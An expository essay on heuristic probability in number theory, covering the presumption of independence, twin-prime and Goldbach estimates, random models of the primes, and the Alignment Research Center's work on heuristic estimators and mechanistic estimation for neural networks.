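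Now apply this to the tests for a number near N, which run up to √N. Since ln √N is half of ln N, the product is about 2e^(−γ)/ln N, or 1.123/ln N. If the tests were independent, that would be the share of numbers near N that pass them all. But the numbers that pass them all are the primes, and their share is 1/ln N. Dividing 1/ln N by the inflated figure gives a final credence of

e^γ / 2 ≈ 0.891,

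whatever the size of N. Taking a larger number doesn't help. For 1,000,003 the figure is a little higher, 89.4%, because the reciprocal of the product is still slightly above e^γ ln x at x = 1,000. According to *Primes in prime number races* (2018), it is above that value at each of the first 10⁸ odd primes.

The early tests contribute little of the error. A number near N = one million that passes the 25 tests up to 97 is either prime or the product of two primes above 97, because 101³ is too large. For each prime p from 101 to 997, about 1 number in p ln(N/p) is p times another prime. These fractions add up to approximately (ln 2)/ln N, and about 1 number in ln N is prime, so there are about 0.69 composites left for every prime. The right credence that the number is prime is therefore about 59%, close to the 60.2% that the multiplication gives.

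The dependence is strong by the last test. Suppose a number near a million has passed every test up to 991. If the tests were independent, the chance that 997 divides it would be 1/997. But if 997 does divide it, the other factor is close to 1,000 and must also have passed all the earlier tests, so it must be prime. About 14.5% of numbers near 1,000 are prime, twice the share near a million. Multiples of 997 therefore pass the earlier tests about twice as often as other numbers of the same size, and the chance that 997 divides the number is about 2/997. Multiplying the probabilities as if the tests were independent underestimates how many numbers the late tests rule out.

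A similar calculation works well for *square-free* numbers (those that no square above 1 divides). The condition for each prime p is that p² does not divide n, which holds for a share 1 − 1/p² of numbers. The product over all primes is 6/π², about 60.79%, which predicts 607,927 square-free numbers in the first million. The actual count is 607,926. The squares of all primes above 1,000 together rule out only about one number in 8,000, whereas in testing for primes, the conditions from 101 to 997 remove about a third of the numbers still left. Multiplying therefore goes wrong when the conditions outside the guarantee have a substantial combined effect, not simply when there are many of them.

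### How many primes to include

George Pólya ran into this problem while studying pairs of primes a fixed distance apart. He had to decide whether the many divisibility conditions were independent and how far up the primes to go, and he suspected the two difficulties were connected. So in *Heuristic Reasoning in the Theory of Numbers* (1959), he tried the method on single primes, where he already knew the answer.

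A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it, which suggests taking the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes p below x. By Mertens' theorem this gives 0.561/ln x, which is less than the true density of 1/ln x. Testing primes above √x is redundant, since a number with no prime factor up to √x is already prime, but each of these primes still shrinks the product. Stopping at √x gives 1.123/ln x, which is too large. Pólya then adjusted the theory to fit the facts, which he said physicists do without hesitation. He stopped the product at x^μ, with μ = e^(−γ) ≈ 0.5615, which gives 1/ln x. For x near a million, the cutoffs x, √x and x^μ give 4.1%, 8.1% and 7.2%, and x^μ is about 2,340.

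He did not claim to understand why this cutoff should work. The difficulty, he wrote in his last footnote, is that the conditions can be treated as independent for a fixed number of primes, but not when the number of primes increases arbitrarily.

Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, use the same cutoff to build a random model of the primes, choosing it so that the product matches the density of the primes as closely as possible. This is reasonable for building a model, but it can't justify the density 1/ln x, because choosing μ requires knowing that density first.

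### Deriving 1/ln x without assuming it

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, derive the density without fitting a cutoff. Their only heuristic step is to treat the divisibility conditions as independent in the absence of any known connection. They use all the primes below x, which Pólya had found gives too small a density, but they also treat the density of those primes as unknown. The rarer the primes are below x, the fewer conditions a number near x has to meet, so the density at x depends on the densities at smaller sizes. They state this relation and its solution, and the argument below includes the steps between them.

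1. Let f(x) be the chance that a number near x is prime. Independence gives f(x) = ∏ (1 − 1/p), over all primes p below x.
2. Take logarithms. For all but the smallest primes, ln(1 − 1/p) is close to −1/p, so ln f(x) is roughly −∑ 1/p plus a constant.
3. A share f(t) of the numbers near t is prime, so replace the sum by an integral: ln f(x) ≈ constant − ∫ f(t)/t dt, up to t = x.
4. Differentiate both sides: f′(x)/f(x) = −f(x)/x. Dividing by −f(x) turns this into the statement that 1/f(x) grows at the rate 1/x.
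5. So 1/f(x) = ln x + C for some constant C, and f(x) = 1/(ln x + C). This differs from 1/ln x by at most a constant multiple of 1/ln² x.

The conclusion is right, but the first step is false for the actual primes. By Mertens' theorem, the product is about 0.5615/ln x, while the density of primes is about 1/ln x. The argument still works because it uses only the rate at which the product shrinks, not its size. If f(x) in step 1 were instead c times the product, for some constant c, taking logarithms would add the constant ln c, which the differentiation in step 4 would remove. The rest of the argument would be unchanged. For the actual primes, c is e^γ, about 1.78. The derivation therefore needs a weaker assumption than independence, namely that the error from treating the conditions as independent approaches a constant factor.

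In 1958 David Hawkins described a sieve for which step 1 is true by construction. It starts with the list 2, 3, 4 and so on, keeps 2, and strikes out each later number with probability 1/2. It then takes the next number still on the list, k, strikes out each number after it with probability 1/k, and continues in the same way. The strikes are independent, and every earlier survivor has a chance to remove a given number, even if that survivor is above the number's square root. Marvin Wunderlich proved that, with probability 1, the survivors obey the prime number theorem. In a run that Snell reports, 149 numbers up to 1,000 survived, compared with 168 actual primes. The logarithm in the theorem therefore appears whenever each survivor k removes about one in k of the later numbers, and doesn't depend on exactly which numbers are prime.

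### What someone gains by stopping early

A logically omniscient reasoner could not raise its credence step by step, as in the table, because it is certain in advance that 1,000,003 will pass the test for 2. In Bayes' theorem, its credence is then divided by 1 instead of 1/2, so passing the test does not change it.

The forum post *A Limited But Better Than Nothing Way To Assign Probabilities to Statements* offers a way around this. In its example, a woman has 53 pennies and wonders whether they will form a rectangle. She wants each failed attempt to find a divisor to make her a little surer that they won't. The post leaves out the axioms of arithmetic and treats "prime" as an unexplained label. The reasoner gets only a few facts, such as that primes have density 1/ln n, that all large primes are odd, and that half of all numbers are odd. These facts are enough for the reasoner to double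 its credence that a large number is prime when it learns that the number is odd. In a timed game of picking primes from a list of large numbers, a program built this way could beat one that had to finish testing each number.

The author conceded in the discussion that the program would still have to be certain of every truth of propositional logic, and working those out can also take impossibly long. A commenter suggested keeping the definition of "prime" and treating the result of each computation as the new evidence. This fits the table better, since the person doing the divisions knows perfectly well what a prime is and has simply not finished. (The commenter's own example, 442,537, starts at 18% because it uses the base-10 logarithm. The natural logarithm gives 7.7%.)

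Someone who reasons this way has usable odds whenever they stop. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* describes a person dividing 67,867,967 by small primes until they get bored. Settling whether it is prime this way could take about a thousand tests. The starting credence that it is prime is 5.5%. The last digit rules out 2 and 5 as divisors, and the digits add up to 56, which rules out 3. These checks require no long division and raise the credence to 20.8%.

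The saving is larger for numbers too big to test by division. About 1 in 460 numbers with 200 digits is prime. Snell picked 400 at random and found two that passed a computer's test for primality, while the expected number at that density is slightly fewer than one. Discarding candidates with a prime factor up to 13 improves the odds to about 1 in 88, and discarding those with a prime factor below 1,000 improves them to about 1 in 37. The 89% problem does not arise here, because these test primes are tiny compared with the square root of the number, which has about 100 digits, so multiplying the shares gives a very accurate result.

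The factor e^γ even belongs in the right answer for *Mersenne primes*, which are primes of the form 2ᵖ − 1. The exponent p must itself be prime, and for odd p no prime up to 2p divides 2ᵖ − 1. By Mertens' theorem, this raises the number's chance of being prime by a factor of about e^γ ln 2p. Mathematicians once guessed that the exponents of successive Mersenne primes grow on average by a factor of 3/2. Carl Pomerance and Hendrik Lenstra independently proposed 2 to the power 1/e^γ instead, which is about 1.476. PrimePages' *Heuristics Model for the Distribution of Mersennes* gives this as the value mathematicians now accept, though nobody has proved it.

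## Treating unconnected conditions as independent

The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3 are independent. Most pairs of mathematical conditions have no such guarantee. For example, the prime number theorem implies that x is prime for about 1/ln N of the numbers x near N, and that x + 2 is prime for about the same share. It does not give the share for which both are prime. Mathematicians who want an estimate usually multiply the two shares anyway. The *presumption of independence* is the rule of estimating the probability of "A and B" as P(A) × P(B) when no connection between A and B is known, and revising the estimate if a connection is found.

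Mathematicians had long reasoned this way before Terence Tao stated the rule in a 2012 blog post. Christiano and colleagues credit the rule to him and ask whether anyone can make it exact. Their argument for it is short, and with the steps filled in it goes as follows.

1. For any A and B, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + c. The number c, the *covariance*, is positive if A and B tend to hold together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.
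2. Someone who has to bet needs an estimate of P(A and B), and therefore an estimate of c.
3. They know of no reason for c to be positive and no reason for it to be negative.
4. So they should estimate c as 0, which leaves P(A) × P(B).

Step 4 is the weak point because the possible values of c are not spread evenly around 0. Two conditions that each have probability 1/100 could hold together anywhere from never to 1 time in 100. The product of their probabilities is 1 in 10,000, very near the bottom of that range, so the midpoint, 1 in 200, might seem a more neutral guess.

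Christiano and colleagues show why the midpoint rule fails. Suppose nobody can prove anything about A or B. The rule gives a credence of 1/2 to each of "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A" and "neither". Exactly one of these is true, so the four credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 2. The product rule, starting from 1/2 for A and for B, gives each of the four cases 1/4.

Other values of c also give credences that add up to 1, so this doesn't prove that 0 is the right choice. When P(B) is 1/2, symmetry justifies choosing 0, because someone who knows of no link has no more reason to connect A with B than with "not B", and should divide the credence in A equally between them. Other values of P(B) lack this symmetry. The product still adds the least information to the two separate probabilities (it has the highest entropy), but the main support for the rule is how well it has worked.

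Tao also gave a version for conditions with a known connection, which treats them as independent once that connection is taken into account. The most familiar example, the twin primes, needs this version.

### Counting twin primes

*Twin primes* are primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. The *twin prime conjecture* is that there are infinitely many such pairs. A number near N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. If we treat the primality of x and x + 2 as independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1/ln²N for x near N, which gives about N/ln²N pairs up to N. For N = one million, this estimate is 5,239, but the true number is 8,169.

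The estimate is too low partly because small primes connect the two conditions. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd as well, and this doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. The prime 3 has the opposite effect. Neither x nor x + 2 is a multiple of 3 only when x leaves remainder 2, which happens for one number in three. Independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the estimate needs multiplying by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any odd prime p, the same reasoning gives the factor

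(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)².

The factors for 5, 7 and 11 are 15/16, 35/36 and 99/100. The running product starts from the 2 for oddness, goes through 1.5, 1.406, 1.367 and 1.354, and settles at about 1.3203. Half of this number, 0.6601…, is the *twin prime constant*, C₂. The factors approach 1 so fast that large primes hardly affect the product. The same is true for the square-free numbers, but large primes caused the problem in the test for whether a single number is prime.

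The formula N/ln²N is also too low for the same reason as x / ln x, and an integral again corrects this. God Plays Dice's *Twin primes* (2007) gives the formula with both corrections:

2C₂ ∫₂ᴺ dt / ln² t.

| Estimate of twin prime pairs up to one million | Pairs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| N/ln²N | 5,239 | 36% too low |
| N/ln²N, corrected for small primes | 6,917 | 15% too low |
| Integral, not corrected for small primes | 6,247 | 24% too low |
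| Integral, corrected for small primes | 8,248 | 1% too high |

The last estimate is 79 too high. If pairs turned up at random with an expected total of 8,248, the count would typically miss that total by about 91, so this error is no larger than chance would produce. Up to 10¹⁰ there are 27,412,679 pairs, and the formula is 1,262 too low, or less than 0.005%. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured in 1923 that the ratio of the count to the formula tends to 1. If they were right, the formula omits no connection that would cause a lasting percentage error in the estimate.

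The method also works for other distances, such as pairs of primes that differ by 6. If x is not a multiple of 3, then x + 6 isn't either, so the factor for 3 is 3/2 instead of 3/4, and there should be twice as many of these pairs as twin primes. There are about 16,400 of them up to a million.

Concluding from these estimates that there are infinitely many pairs requires using the presumption a second time. The expected number of pairs grows without limit as N grows. If the pairs are also independent of one another, the probability that they ever stop is 0, so the estimated probability of the twin prime conjecture is 1.

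### Chance and unnoticed connections

The only primes x and x + 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet the first step used for x and x + 2 gives the same prediction here, about 5,239 pairs up to a million and, again with probability 1, infinitely many in total. The correction for small primes reduces the estimate to 0, because the share of x for which neither x nor x + 1 is even is 0, not the 1/4 that independence would give.

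Christiano and colleagues use this example to distinguish two ways such an estimate can be wrong. The first is chance. Each x between 10,000 and 10,100 has about a 1 in 100 probability of starting a twin prime pair, so they expect about one pair in that range, and finding none or several would not be very surprising. The second is *defeasibility*, the possibility that someone later notices a connection that changes the estimate completely.

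It can be hard to tell whether an unexpected count comes from luck or from a connection that the estimate left out. There are four twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If the average were one pair, four or more would occur about 2% of the time. Correcting for small primes raises the average to about 1.6 and the probability of four or more to about 7%, so a missing connection accounts for part of what looked like luck.

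Such a calculation gives the probability of an outcome if the conditions have no connections beyond those already allowed for. Because it assumes there are no further connections, it cannot also give the probability that some exist. This is how the argument about x and x + 1 could assign probability 1 to a false conclusion.

A bettor has to allow separately for the chance that number theorists have missed an important connection between the conditions. Someone who is 95% sure that no such connection remains, and who would give the twin prime conjecture even odds if one did, should be 97.5% sure of the conjecture (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975). The 95% is a judgement about how likely number theorists are to have missed something. It corresponds to the second part of Gowers's argument, that there is probably no explanation for the miracle that would be needed to make the conjecture false.

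### From frequencies to every even number

Counts of instances are poor evidence that something always or never happens. The presumption of independence can provide better evidence, because it lets us estimate how many exceptions to expect. The standard example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have checked it by computer up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The expected number of exceptions beyond that point can be estimated in four steps.

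1. An even number n can be split into two parts in about n/2 ways. Each part is prime with a probability of at least about 1/ln n, since both parts are smaller than n and smaller numbers are more often prime.
2. If the two parts are independent, the expected number of splits into two primes is at least n/(2 ln²n). The small primes raise this by a factor of at least 1.32, which the calculation can safely leave out.
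3. If the different splits are independent too, the probability that all of them fail is about e^(−n/(2 ln²n)). At n = 4 × 10¹⁸ the expected number of successful splits is about 1.09 × 10¹⁵, and the probability that there are none is about 10 to the power −4.7 × 10¹⁴.
4. Add up these probabilities for all larger even numbers. Each is smaller than the one before by about one part in 2,000, so the total is only about 2,000 times the first.

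The expected number of exceptions is therefore a decimal point followed by some 470 trillion zeros before the first other digit.

The same formula is much less reassuring for small numbers. It gives 100 an expected 2.4 splits and a 9% chance of being an exception, and it gives 1,000 an expected 10.5 splits and a chance of about 1 in 36,000. The actual counts are 6 and 28. Large numbers have far more ways to satisfy the conjecture than small ones, so almost all the risk of an exception is among small numbers, where people have checked every case.

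The derivation depends most heavily on step 3, which treats some 10¹⁸ splits of the same number as jointly independent. The 470 trillion zeros should not be taken literally, but the conclusion needs a much weaker assumption than joint independence. If every set of four splits of n were independent, a standard inequality would limit the expected number of exceptions beyond 4 × 10¹⁸ to about 6 trillionths. Independence of every pair would not be enough, because the corresponding limits for the individual numbers add up to infinity. Step 4 needs no independence, since expected numbers add up whether or not the events are connected.

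Goldbach's conjecture and the claim that li(x) always exceeds the number of primes up to x both held in every case that anyone had computed, but only Goldbach's conjecture also had an argument that exceptions should become rarer. Exceptions to the li(x) claim are rare, but their share on the logarithmic scale does not shrink as x grows, so their expected total grows without bound.

Mathematicians have proved much less than these estimates predict. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart, and by 2014 mathematicians had reduced the bound to 246. According to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), it fell in the summer of 2026 to 240, then to 212 and then, with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, to 186. The twin prime conjecture, which requires a bound of 2, was still unproved. No proof of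 Goldbach's conjecture appears to have been announced either.

Statements about which conjectures remain unproved now need a date, because hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised form, found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that a day later independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. If the proof stands, Rubinstein and Sarnak's figures for prime races depend on one unproved assumption instead of two. Nobody knows how to derive the twin prime conjecture or Goldbach's conjecture from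 either form of the hypothesis.

### Fermat's equation, right and wrong

Fermat's last theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is larger than 2. Andrew Wiles completed its proof in the 1990s, so we can test the presumption of independence against it. Christiano and colleagues work through an argument that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam published in 1971. For a given a, take b no larger than a, so that the sum aⁿ + bⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ. That range contains about aⁿ numbers. The number of sums in it is a, and the number of possible values of cⁿ is less than a. If the sums and the values of cⁿ are unconnected, the expected number of matches is proportional to 1/aⁿ⁻².

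Adding this up over all a gives a finite total when n is at least 4. The estimated probability that any solution exists is 2.8% for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5 and 0.005% for all larger n together. For n = 3 the total grows without limit, but so slowly that only about three solutions should appear for values up to a million. The argument predicts that, with probability 1, the cubic equation has infinitely many solutions, when in fact it has none.

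A search up to a million would have found no solutions. The estimate gave this outcome a probability of about 5%, so it would have been only weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. The error was to treat possible solutions of different sizes as independent. They are connected by an algebraic identity that turns any solution of the cubic equation into a larger one. Further work shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

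Christiano and colleagues regard this failure as unusual and give a case where the presumption did better than an expert. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. The same kind of estimate predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

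Anyone who tried values of d up to 400,000 would have found no solution and might have sided with Euler.

Christiano and colleagues estimated how many open problems have this kind of support, using a random sample from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find an argument they considered convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures, and that a specialist could probably do so for more than 90%. About 30% of the conjectures follow from Cramér's random model of the primes. The researchers advise against taking these figures too seriously, since they judged their own arguments and had no way to measure how often an equally convincing argument supports something false.

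### Estimating from a list of arguments

A computer can check a formal proof, but no program can yet check an argument like the one for Goldbach's conjecture. Christiano and colleagues propose looking for a *heuristic estimator*. Its inputs are a precisely defined quantity X and a set of arguments about X, and its output is a best guess at X. To estimate the probability of a statement, let X be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a complete proof, while a heuristic estimator always gives a number, even with no arguments at all. They want it to have six properties:

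- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- If it receives a proof that X is at least 0, its estimate is at least 0, whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimate.
- The order of the arguments and any repetitions make no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its separate estimates.

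They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Two of the properties are not yet precise, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it connects two quantities.

They did not require that a valid argument never make the estimate worse, although this property might seem essential. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has doubled the error. The same thing happened with the estimate for a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴. Checking a = 6 reduced the estimated probability of a solution from 2.8% to 2.3%, and allowing for common factors reduced it to 1.4%. Allowing for the uneven spacing of fourth powers then raised it to 1.7%, and allowing for their remainders on division by 5 raised it to 2.2%. All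 four corrections were legitimate, but there is no solution, so the last two moved the estimate away from the truth.

Someone who chooses which valid arguments to present can therefore mislead even a perfect estimator. Allowing for known connections brings a further risk. If someone may pick any property of the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with that property, they can reach any conclusion. Number theorists use judgement to avoid this, but a program would need a rule.

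Christiano and colleagues suggest starting with logic circuits, where the task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. The simplest method treats the two inputs of every gate as independent. In their three-input example, this gives 30/64, or about 47%, instead of the correct 25%, because two gates share an input. Tracking selected correlations can help, but their method for doing so often produced "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

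*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) later added another requirement. Its guiding principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, an estimator might estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any digit is computed, each counts as 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits are computed, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. At the start, the best guess at any later estimate should also be 90, because an estimator that expected to end up lower should already have lowered its estimate.

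A program could meet this requirement by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case, so the paper also considers an external test, which requires that the errors average zero over a known range of problems and show no relation to certain simple predictors. For one such problem, involving products of normally distributed quantities, the paper proves that finding even the best estimate of a restricted kind is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. An estimator that is both general and fast may therefore achieve only approximate accuracy.

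### Must every coincidence have a reason?

Presuming independence is safest if every surprising exception has a cause that someone could find. Gowers's no-coincidence principle expresses this hope informally, and the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns it into a conjecture about circuits. The centre is the AI safety non-profit where Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their 2022 paper.

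The conjecture concerns *reversible* circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The supposed coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. The expected number of such outputs is therefore 1,024, and the chance of none at all is about e^(−1024), or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The calculation has the same form as the one for Goldbach's conjecture.

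The conjecture is that there is a fast program that checks a circuit using a short piece of advice. For every circuit with the unlikely property, some advice makes the program accept, but the program rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The advice represents the reason for the coincidence. It need not be a proof, since the program may wrongly accept some circuits. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable logical formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most computer scientists believe that NP = coNP is false.

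Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the centre suspects that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle it, because they may not rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. Dunbar and Aaronson propose testing the idea on neural networks with random weights in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). They show that the outputs of very wide networks are nearly independent exactly when the function applied at each unit is nonlinear and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs.

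### Competing with random samples

The goal of the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) is a *mechanistic* estimate, one deduced from how a system works, that is at least as accurate as running the system on random inputs for the same amount of time. The advantage over random sampling is largest for rare events. If an event requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Detecting it by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

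The same essay gives an example in which the two kinds of evidence lead to different estimates. A system has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampler estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator is supposed to answer 100/2ⁿ, adjusting only for the 100 known cases, until it receives an argument that explains them. Someone betting on the average should use the sampler's estimate, since 100 out of 100 is overwhelming evidence that some reason exists. The mechanistic rule is useful for finding that reason, but it would be a bad rule for setting credences while the reason is unknown.

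The first problem that the Alignment Research Center reports solving with a mechanistic estimate is finding the chance that a random direction lies on the chosen side of each of several random planes. The centre then turned to *multilayer perceptrons*, simple neural networks that pass numbers through successive layers. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it. For two quantities X and Y, the average of XY is the product of their averages plus a covariance, and presuming independence means setting the covariance to 0. Covariances are the simplest *joint cumulants*, numbers that measure the connections within a group of quantities. The method tracks these numbers from layer to layer for small groups and ignores most of them for larger groups.

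Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the method reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof requires random weights, polynomial functions at the units and a sufficiently small target error. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and a common non-polynomial function, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

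These networks are untrained, so few strong connections exist among large groups of units. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make such connections much more important, and the method would have to be told which ones to follow. *AlgZoo*, also from the Center, says that for one trained model with only 432 parameters, even matching sampling with a mechanistic estimate would be a major research breakthrough.

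## Where random models of the primes go wrong

The estimate for twin primes treats two conditions as independent. In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér extended this assumption to the primality of every whole number. His model is the best-known *random model of the primes*, a random set built to share known properties of the primes and to predict others. It includes each n from 3 upwards with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others.

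This simple rule reproduces much of the primes' expected behavior. With probability 1, the number of members of the random set up to x stays within roughly √x of li(x), and the corresponding statement about the primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

### The largest gaps

Cramér used the model to ask how far apart neighbouring primes can be. With the small steps filled in, the calculation is as follows.

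1. Near x, each number stays out of the set with probability 1 − 1/ln x. The chance that y numbers in a row all stay out is therefore about e^(−y/ln x).
2. Write y = c ln²x. The chance becomes e^(−c ln x), which is x^(−c).
3. Such a stretch could start at about x different places, so the expected number of empty stretches up to x is about x^(1−c).
4. If c is below 1, this number grows without limit. If c is above 1, it tends to 0. So the largest gap up to x should be about ln²x.

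Cramér proved a result of this kind for his random set and suggested that something similar holds for the primes. Nobody has proved or disproved this suggestion, known as *Cramér's conjecture*. In tables up to 10¹⁸, the gap that comes closest to ln²x, at 0.92 times that value, is the gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. Pintz (2007), in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, calls the agreement with the data relatively good, but not very good.

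Cramér's conjecture remains open, and the proven bounds are far from settling it. The best upper bound on the largest gap between primes up to x is a constant times x^0.525, while the lower bound that five mathematicians published in 2018 grows only slightly faster than ln x. In August 2026, a manuscript that lists OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol as its author improved that lower bound, and Boris Alexeev released a computer-checkable version of the proof.

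The model is obviously flawed because half the members of the random set are even. Mathematicians knew this, and for questions about close neighbours they used corrections like the one for twin primes. In 1985 Helmut Maier showed that the flaw also matters over longer intervals, where they had expected it not to.

### Maier's theorem

Primes near x have a density of about 1/ln x, so the interval from x to x + (ln x)^A, for a fixed power A, should contain about (ln x)^(A−1) of them. In Cramér's model, the ratio of the count to this estimate tends to 1 whenever A is above 2. Maier proved that for the actual primes the ratio has no limit for any A above 1. For each such A, there are arbitrarily large x where the count exceeds the estimate by at least some fixed percentage, and others where it falls short by at least some fixed percentage.

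The argument, mostly as Pintz presents it, has six steps.

1. Pick a number z and strike out all multiples of the primes up to z. Call the numbers that remain *candidates*. Every prime above z is a candidate. By Mertens' theorem, candidates make up about 0.5615/ln z of all numbers.
2. The numbers from 1 to z^λ don't contain the average share of candidates. When λ is between 1 and 2, the only candidates there are 1 and the primes above z, since the product of two such primes is larger than z². Their share is about 1/(λ ln z), which is 1.78/λ times the average. That is 19% too many for λ = 1.5 and 11% too few for λ = 2. In 1937 A. A. Buchstab worked out the factor for every λ. It approaches 1 as λ grows, but it keeps crossing from one side of 1 to the other.
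3. The pattern of candidates repeats with a period P, the product of all primes up to z. The stretch of length z^λ after any multiple of P therefore has the same surplus or shortage as the first.
4. Write many of these stretches in rows, one under another. All the numbers in a column leave the same remainder on division by P. A theorem of Patrick Gallagher implies that, for suitable z and rows far enough out, primes are about equally common in every column of candidates. The whole array then has the same percentage surplus or shortage of primes as of candidates, and at least one row must deviate by that much.
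5. Since ln P is about z, the rows can lie near an x for which ln x is not much larger than z. Their length is then close to (ln x)^λ.
6. This gives either a surplus or a shortage for each λ. To get the other one, take longer rows whose factor lies on the opposite side of 1 and cut them into pieces of the required length. Some piece must deviate at least as much as its row.

For A = 2.1, Buchstab's factor is about 0.93, so for arbitrarily large x, some intervals of length (ln x)^2.1 contain about 7% fewer primes than the model predicts.

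Cramér's model ignores divisibility by small primes. The members of his random set are spread equally over all the remainders on division by 2, 3, 5 and so on, whereas a prime leaves remainder 0 only when divided by itself. This makes no difference in most intervals. Atle Selberg showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the model's expected count is right for almost all x if the interval's length grows faster than ln²x, so Maier's intervals are rare exceptions.

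### Two repairs

Andrew Granville repaired the model in 1995. For numbers near x, his version first removes every number with a prime factor up to a limit slightly below ln x. It then includes each remaining number independently, with a probability high enough to restore the overall density of 1/ln x. The resulting random set has the irregularities that Maier found and the right long-run frequency of twin primes.

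It also predicts larger gaps. In a stretch of length y, about ln²x, that follows a multiple of all the small primes, the candidates are roughly the primes up to y, because the limit on the small primes is about √y. There are about y/ln y of these candidates, and an average stretch of this length has 2e^(−γ) ≈ 1.1229 times as many. With fewer candidates, the stretch is more likely to contain no primes, and the x^(−c) in Cramér's calculation becomes x^(−c/1.1229). The largest gap should therefore be at least about 1.12 ln²x.

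Banks and colleagues build their random set by sieving. For each prime p, they pick one of the p possible remainders on division by p at random and remove the numbers with that remainder. A number n stays in the set if it survives this step for every prime up to about n^0.5615. (The ordinary sieve always removes remainder 0 and stops at √n.) Each random pick removes many numbers, so numbers do not survive independently of one another.

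In this model the largest gap depends on how few numbers can remain in a stretch of length y after striking out the numbers with one chosen remainder modulo each prime up to about √y. Finding that minimum is an unsolved problem. Number theorists suspect that striking out the multiples of every prime leaves about as few as possible. If so, the largest gap is about 1.12 ln²x, matching Granville's lower bound. The proven bounds also allow a gap whose ratio to ln²x keeps growing forever, though very slowly. Banks and colleagues show that Granville's model has exactly the same uncertainty, so both models give the same predictions for gaps, but the random sieve reproduces the expected counts of prime pairs and triples much more accurately.

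The ratio would be unbounded if there were *exceptional zeros*, hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of functions related to the zeta function. The generalised Riemann hypothesis implies that there are none, so the proof announced in 2026 would rule them out if it is correct.

The following table compares the predictions at the record gap of 1,132.

| Prediction for the largest gap up to x | Formula | Value at the record |
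|---|---|---|
| Cramér's model | ln²x | 1,230 |
| Both repaired models, if number theorists' suspicion is right | 1.1229 ln²x | 1,381 |
| J. H. Cadwell's 1971 formula | ln x (ln x − ln ln x) | 1,105 |

The repaired models' predictions are furthest from the actual gap, but this is weak evidence against them. The ratio of Cadwell's formula to ln²x tends to 1, yet at this size the formula is still 10% below ln²x. Corrections that vanish in the limit can therefore be about as large here as the 12% difference between the models, so tables of gaps are not yet enough to choose between them.

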